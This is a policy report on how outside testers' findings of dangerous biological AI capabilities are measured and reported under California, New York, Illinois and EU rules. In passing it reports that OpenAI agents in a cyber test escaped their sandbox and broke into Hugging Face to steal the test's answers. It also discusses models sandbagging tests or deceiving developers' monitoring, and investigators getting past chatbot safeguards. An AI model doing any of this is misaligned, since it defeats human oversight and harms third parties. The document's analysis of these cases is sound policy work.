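# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities found by outside testers: company duties and whistleblower protection

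## What is a dangerous-capability finding, and who can report it?

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result suggesting that an AI model can do something that could materially contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train the models, look for such results before a release and invite outside organisations to do the same. A patchwork of state, federal and European rules determines who must report a finding to the authorities, how fast, and who may speak up without risking a job or a lawsuit. Legislators wrote most of those rules with accidents, attacks and broken laws in mind, rather than test results.

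In biology, testers ask about uplift, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains as the level of assistance a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Biological uplift is how much more someone can do towards making or using a biological weapon with a model than without it. A model that recites a textbook page, even an alarming one, gives little uplift to someone who could find the book in a library. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes studies that compare how people do on a task with a model and with existing tools such as internet search.

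### Why outsiders test unreleased models

Pre-release testing takes place before a developer makes a model available to customers or the public. Developers do much of it in-house. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, they bring in outsiders to apply methods the developer did not choose and to add capacity where its own staff runs short. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that a company that checks only its own work tends to confirm what it already believes. Governments also want to know what upcoming models can do, and the AI Security Institute points out that a state tester can apply national security expertise to the results.

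Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block suspicious queries. Biosecurity testers ask for versions without either safeguard to find out what the model could do for someone who gets past them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, asks for this as standard practice.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such a test can find. OpenAI switched off the model's biological filters for the nonprofit and also supplied a "railfree" version without the trained refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists also questioned the railfree version by hand and judged that it gave experts meaningful uplift on some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although a human still had to supply judgement.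 After OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, SecureBio tested its safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. A developer that cites its safeguards in response to a worrying result therefore has to say how well they work.

Outside testers seldom get much time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with a later model, Astra, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that limited access and short deadlines lead testers to miss some capabilities and to overestimate others, because they cannot re-run their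 tests or see enough context. So a finding tends to reach the developer late, from people who have had little time to check it. The strength of such results is hard to judge, and a developer may have good reason to doubt one.

### Finding, incident and breach

A finding concerns what a model can do. An incident is something that has happened, such as a person getting hurt, a power station going down, or a thief copying the model. A breach is a broken rule, whether or not harm followed. Each can occur without the other two, and very different legal rules apply to them.

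Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, produced a finding in spring 2026. They posed as ordinary users of four well-known AI products, got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours of testing, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they judged the resulting plans largely viable but agreed that they had run too few trials for statistical significance. No attack took place, so this was a finding rather than an incident. The attack that year on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was an incident. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's own autonomous systems carried it out. A developer that files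 a compulsory document late has committed a breach, even if its model is harmless.

Most reporting duties apply to incidents. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises those models (European Commission, 2025). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident", but it also treats what must be reported as an event, since the California Legislature asks for the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies as one. The only date a test result has is the day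 the tester made the finding.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations, but a dangerous-capability finding is a risk without a violation. SB 53 follows this pattern, with a partial exception. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that every employee whose contract falls under California law is protected when reporting a violation of the act. Only "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation.

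The gap is older than these statutes. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports of harm, covers only tangible harms from AI systems already in use. In their proposal, they list evidence of dangerous capabilities separately from harms and safety incidents. They count near misses, meaning harms that almost happened, as incidents. That seems right, since in a near miss something went wrong and luck or a safeguard stopped it, while a finding involves no such event.

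The separation is not complete, because California also requires large developers to submit confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, and a finding could appear in one of those. Whether a law on "AI safety reporting" covers a test result depends on what triggers the duty to report.

### Who can report

Legislators place reporting duties on the developer because it has the fullest information and controls the release. It is harder to establish how developers handle bad news internally. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, cites the problem of limited visibility into how they monitor, escalate and respond to biological risk findings before and after a release.

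The developer's employees learn of findings by running tests, reading outside testers' reports or acting as those testers' contact. They may disagree with their managers' decisions, and their interests can then conflict with the company's. Whistleblower law exists because of such conflicts.

Contracted testers are outside organisations or government institutes that get access to a model under an agreement with the developer. Private testers include SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Their agreements usually include confidentiality terms, and when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute and a US Commerce Department office recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for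 Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the US office has done more than 40 evaluations, often of versions with reduced safeguards. It also emphasises that developers take part voluntarily and that the office cannot block a release. A private tester has to decide whether to report a result to the government, while a government tester is already part of it.

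A public body may not be independent of the companies, either. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose aims include keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

In autumn 2026 a new kind of contracted tester appeared, the embedded assessor, who works with some of a developer's internal systems and staff. OpenAI announced that people from four organisations would take on this role. NPR reports that if an employee approaches an assessor from Apollo Research, one of the four, without OpenAI's prior clearance, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a test result could therefore hardly use that assessor to raise the concern discreetly outside the company.

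Independent researchers test models without any agreement with the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says they offer numbers and diversity that no contractor can match, and are free of commercial ties. (It calls contracted testers "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for people without a contract. OpenAI and much of the press use "third-party" for contracted testers too, so the term is best avoided.) Independent researchers normally get access to a model only after its release, with its safeguards on. Findings made before release will therefore almost always come from one of the other three groups, and by the time an independent researcher finds the same capability, people can already use it.

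### Two routes and five recipients

Information about a finding can reach the authorities by two legal routes. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty, usually on the company, to tell an authority about a defined event or result within a set time. A protected disclosure is a voluntary report by an individual, and the law reduces the risk of making one by forbidding retaliation.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for compulsory reporting of capabilities as well as incidents, and for whistleblower protection for employees. Including capabilities would extend the reporting duty to findings that a duty limited to incidents would not cover. On an ordinary reading, however, the word "employees" excludes the staff of an outside tester.

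A developer can also simply promise to report dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's stated aim to share relevant information with government authorities if it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The paper gave that developer 50% for sharing its results because the developer can still choose what to share. For outside testers, a bigger weakness is that the promise depends on the developer's own assessment, so it doesn't apply if the developer thinks the tester is wrong.

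The developer is the obvious first recipient of a report, since it can fix the model or delay it. A regulator may be able to compel action, and a security agency may know whether anyone is trying to do what the model now makes easier. Other developers may be about to release models with the same capability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that warning others of a new risk of criminal misuse may be in a company's or country's own interest. A report could also go to the public, since it bears the risk.

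A detailed biological finding should not go to all of these recipients, because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could enable harm if it spread. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send reports only to government bodies that can keep secrets, understand the material, have the authority to act and are independent. They suggest that biosecurity agencies might be preferred for biological findings. Under their proposal, other developers would receive information about risks only if they contributed their own. SecureBio publishes reports on its assessments but withholds hazardous material, and says so when an omission materially affects its conclusions. Testers can thus make public that a problem exists and share the details only with a much smaller group.

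### The running case

An invented case makes it possible to put the same facts to each set of rules.

On day 0, a biosecurity organisation under contract to a developer is testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Its results suggest that the model substantially helps novices with a laboratory task relevant to weapons. The developer disputes the result and plans to release the model on day 30. The tester has signed a confidentiality agreement.

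In this case there is only a finding. Nobody has stolen the model or used it to hurt anyone, and nothing shows that the developer has broken a law. The developer may be acting in good faith, and could argue that the tester overestimated how much the model helps or that customers will get a version that refuses such requests.

Thirty days is generous by industry standards. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. But even within 30 days, a second evaluation would be hard to fit in. The 20 business days that AEF-1 mentions for one amount to four weeks, so the parties would have to agree to it almost immediately to get results before the release.

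The facts raise these questions:

- Does the result on day 0 start a legal clock for the developer, or does a clock start only if someone comes to harm after day 30?
- Who decides whether the finding counts, when the tester and the developer disagree about it?
- Must the tester tell a government? If it need not, may it do so despite the agreement it signed?
- Suppose the tester as an organisation keeps quiet. What protects a scientist on its staff who goes to the authorities alone, or an employee of the developer who has read the results and does the same?
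- Which office would take the report, and could it do anything before day 30?
- Would other developers hear about it, and in how much detail?
- If a researcher with no contract found the same capability in the released model on day 31, would that person be in a better position than the tester or a worse one?

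## How certain is a finding of biological uplift?

Testers cannot measure biological uplift directly, because that would mean letting people try to make a weapon, giving half of them the model, and counting the successes. Instead, they measure something safer and infer the danger from it. Their methods range from written questions, which a developer can put to every new model, to laboratory trials that take months. Fewer people have run the tests that are closer to real laboratory work.

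### From question sets to the laboratory

Question sets are the cheapest method. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions, with images, about virology experiments. Developers publish their models' scores in system cards, the documents released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 59% for the model and an average of 22.1% for experts.

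Other question sets give less clear results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes 108 questions about published laboratory protocols with errors planted in them. ChatGPT agent beat OpenAI's earlier models on these questions but scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On another set, which covers tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing the work, the agent did better than the 80th-percentile PhD expert but worse than the experts' consensus. Whether the model was above or below "expert level" depended on the questions and on which expert score OpenAI compared it with.

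Some automated tests give the model a long task instead of a question. Anthropic has two in which a model must plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and it counts any score above 0.80 as notable. None of these tests involves a human user, so a high score is evidence of what the model knows, but only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with it.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, work with the model for some hours and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a median rating of 2 from the biology experts, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave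 it 0. Experts can follow up vague answers and notice things that a marked test would miss, but their ratings are opinions about how much somebody else would benefit.

How much the agent helps depends heavily on who is using it. The seven experts OpenAI invited thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent got some details wrong in ways that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

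Measuring uplift properly requires a comparison group. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This design measures uplift more directly than any question set, but the groups were very small and the trial tested written plans, not laboratory work.

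Testers remove the safeguards partly because a refusal is scored the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in red-teaming and in several automated tests, so it took those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training. Even that version occasionally refused. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), any reassuring result assumes, among other things, that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It also assumes that a model that fails the chosen proxy task could not do the dangerous one.

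They worry about false reassurance. A false alarm is also possible, if a model does well on the proxy but the person using it still fails in the lab.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for that gap in a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

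Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had to pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

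The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was whether a participant completed all three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The other results lean towards a benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional significance (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

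Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. They estimated an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

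The null result rules out less than it seems to. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The internet group had five successes, and the model group would have needed 13 to reach significance at the usual 5% level on the same test. Even ten successes, twice as many, would have been reported as "no significant difference". The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on beginners using those models, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

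Participants in the study also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make an attacker's job harder. But an attacker might have more training, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's most useful result is its contrast with the question sets. In an essay published by METR (2026) and by GovAI as *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the trial's researchers writes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants had access to o3 but rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. When they asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials.

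Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Expert-written questions may overstate how much a model helps people who cannot phrase such questions or spot a bad answer, or four hours of training in using the models may have been too little. If the second explanation is right, uplift could grow as people get used to the tools, even without a better model.

Models and their users have changed since then, and no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. GovAI's version of the essay calls for a new trial every six months but acknowledges that rigorous long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. Anthropic ran no tests with human participants for Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5.

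Even a clear result from a new trial would not show how much success in a laboratory adds to danger in the world. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the same exercise shows how hard such judgements are. The forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the central tasks.

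### How developers decide without proof

OpenAI had to make a decision while the trial was still running. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which its own safety policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and admitted that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. It argued that earlier models were already close to that level, and that several improvements that each look minor can together take a model past it.

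OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August. Participants in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 as soon as it came out, so some of them may have spent the last two weeks of the trial using a model that OpenAI was treating as dangerous in the hands of novices. The null result does not show that OpenAI was wrong, because two weeks is a short time and a precaution can be sensible even when the danger turns out to be small.

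Anthropic had taken a similar approach a little earlier. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the uplift its policy guarded against, and released it under stricter safeguards.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team would not need one of the few world-leading specialists.

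Anthropic treats its 2026 models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes the threshold, but it reasons that both are more capable than earlier models it had already treated as CB-1 despite uncertainty. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* puts the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same category.

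The wording varies even within one document. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed results it concludes only that they "may cross" the threshold. The difference hardly matters to the company's engineers, because the same safeguards follow either way, but it would matter a great deal under a law that depended on whether the developer had *determined* that its model was dangerous.

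The CB-2 verdict rests more on judgement. In June, Anthropic called the verdict for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A month later, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, yet Anthropic ranked it as less capable. This was partly because of a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours to plan and run a protein-design project, aiming for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other.

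For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also paired five biologists with experts in using AI and asked them to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from the generalists', so the model seems to have substituted for scarce expertise. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outsider could weigh that evidence differently. In a published independent review, MCNAIR points out that the verdict depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are hard for anyone else to repeat.

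Developers can change their thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", until Anthropic adopted the present wording and called the change a clarification. The new test looks harder to meet. If a law used a developer's own threshold, the legal standard would change whenever the developer edited that threshold.

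### What evidence should trigger a report?

Drafters of a duty to report findings must decide how much evidence is needed to trigger the reporting deadline. A legislature choosing between three rules could apply each to what is known about the models of mid-2025.

| The developer must report if... | Evidence | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| a controlled trial proves that the model raises novices' success | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; P = 0.759 (Hong and colleagues) | No |
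| it cannot rule out that the model doubles novices' success | Estimate of 1.4 per typical task, interval 0.74 to 2.62 (Hong and colleagues) | Yes |
| the model matches the average expert on a virology test | o3 outperformed 94% of experts (METR) | Yes |

Small changes in the wording of these rules would reverse the answers. If "proves" meant "makes more likely than not", the 85.5% probability of some benefit would require the developer to report. If the second rule set the threshold at tripling instead of doubling, the interval would exclude it and no report would be due. A score rule based on OpenAI's protocol questions, with the median expert's score as the threshold, would not have required a report on ChatGPT agent.

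Requiring proof of uplift delays the report. The trial's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out the following February. Requiring proof also rewards a developer for not looking for uplift, since a company that runs a small trial, or none, will never have anything to report.

A "cannot rule out" rule reverses that incentive, because only good testing releases a developer from the duty. But Anthropic already treats models from its Sonnet, Opus and Mythos lines as having CB-1 capabilities, so an authority would receive a report with almost every release and would struggle to identify the alarming ones. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, for outside experts to review. They intend this for decisions about halting development, but the same list would help an official sort precautionary reports.

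Fixed score thresholds are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but they are more arbitrary than they look. Opus 5 passed one of Anthropic's 0.80 thresholds with a score of 0.802. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order, although the company sees no meaningful difference. Thresholds also go out of date. Both models score more than twice the expert average, so that threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models.

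Stopping a release should require stronger evidence than reporting a finding, because a report burdens the developer far less than a delay does. A test score or a tester's written judgement could be enough for a prompt confidential notice, provided the notice included the reasons to doubt the result.

In the running case, a rule that required proof would produce no report before the release on day 30, because a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer would have to report unless it had evidence that the tester was wrong, so disputing the result would not be enough. Under a fixed-score rule, the duty to report would depend on whether the tester had used the test named in the law.

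## What must developers report under US state law?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report to the state. The trigger for an urgent report is a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same words. None of them makes a test result a trigger, however strong the evidence. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the model for the other two, so its wording answers most questions about all three.

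### Which companies and which risks

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training run. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

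Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report when it releases a model, so CalMatters was not quite right to write that the law only targets large developers. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that doesn't report an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk a fine under it.

Much of the act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing at least one of these things:

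- giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The enacted threshold is lower than the 100 deaths cited in some commentary, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The 100 figure comes from a draft that a California State Assembly committee analysed in mid-2025.

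How the act applies to biology depends largely on the meaning of "expert-level assistance", which it does not define. The phrase describes the help rather than the person who gets it, so talking a novice through a step that normally takes a specialist would seem to qualify. A developer could argue that correcting beginners' mistakes is not expert-level work.

The definition also excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Uplift studies make a similar comparison. A tester who had shown only that a model recites published protocols would not have shown a catastrophic risk. The case would be stronger if the tester had shown the model working out why a particular experiment failed, since a website cannot do that for each user.

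### Four kinds of incident

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

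A biological finding made before release usually fits none of these categories. All of them except deception require harm, and nobody has been harmed at that point. The deception category doesn't apply either, because a model that answers a virologist's questions well is not deceiving anyone.

An exception might arise if a model recognised a biology test and deliberately did badly on it, and the tester caught it. That would be deception outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. But for the exception to apply, the model would have to be deceiving the developer and not only the outside tester, and the test would have to count as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Both points are arguable. Even then, the developer would be reporting the deception and would mention the biological capability only as background.

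This is odd because the legislature declares, in the findings at the start of the act, that prompt incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Courts must also read the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A lawyer could use both passages to argue that a finding of dangerous capabilities is reportable, but I would not expect the argument to succeed against a definition that specifies death or bodily injury.

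 New York's legislature repeated nearly the same statement of purpose alongside the same definition.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it is not a general duty to warn. A developer that learns of a danger from a test result alone has no duty to report it under either deadline.

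The report can be short. The state's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Members of the public can also file incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they and developers can submit reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. An outside tester could therefore report a biological finding, but would have trouble explaining why it qualifies, and the office could leave the report unread.

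### What California receives without an incident

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services their confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Internal use means the developer's own use of a model, for example to write code or run experiments.

A result about what novices could do with a model after its release is not obviously about internal use, though it could be if the developer also considered, for example, an employee misusing the version without safeguards. The developer decides what its assessment covers, so it has considerable control over whether the result appears in the summary.

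Even if a finding appears in an internal-use summary, it may not reach anyone who can judge it. The law lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not list the summaries among the documents the office may share. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls such restrictions confusing, because these assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

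The transparency report comes closer to covering a finding. A frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new model. In it, a large developer must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own safety framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

The timing of the transparency report depends on the word "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to produce a report when it sends an unreleased model to SecureBio for evaluation, or for a model that never leaves the company.

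The developer writes the summary and may redact it to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, among other things. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew of an outside tester's alarming result would be taking a legal risk if it published only its own reassuring one, but would probably be safe if it mentioned the tester's result and explained why it disagreed.

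SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards apply when they are reached, and how it uses outside assessors. If a developer's framework firmly promised to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, California could fine the developer for failing to do so. But the developer chooses the wording, and a stated "aim" to share information would be hard to enforce. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

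Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute over what such a promise meant. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

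Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state-commissioned report that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

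### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first of these laws to require independent safety audits.

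| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
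| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First official summary of incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 | Due by 1 January 2029 |

The "reasonable belief" wording matters more than the number of hours. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. That would help in a dispute between a developer and a tester, if the dispute were about an incident.

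In all three states, the public can report incidents, but officials only have to review the reports that come from developers. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is higher than California's for repeat offenders. New York's office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, so a finding in a summary could reach a specialist.

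New York is also the state best placed to require reports of findings without a new statute. Its office can make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are modest, such as further information after an incident. A rule requiring developers to report test results would go further than these, and a developer might well challenge it, but the list of examples is not exhaustive.

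California's office has no comparable power under SB 53. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

Each state can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets an equivalent or stricter standard for incident reports, and developers can then comply by following that standard instead. California can designate a federal standard even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state, while New York requires developers to send its office copies of whatever they report to federal authorities.

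### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 was the first serious test of the definition. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, exploited a previously unknown security flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

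Most people would call this an AI safety incident. Under the statutes it is doubtful. "Loss of control" is a fair description of what happened, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the behaviours named in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. Only the deception category is left, and Arnold and Llerena take its conditions in turn:

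- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. They may also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, public reports did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This condition is arguably met. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
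- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

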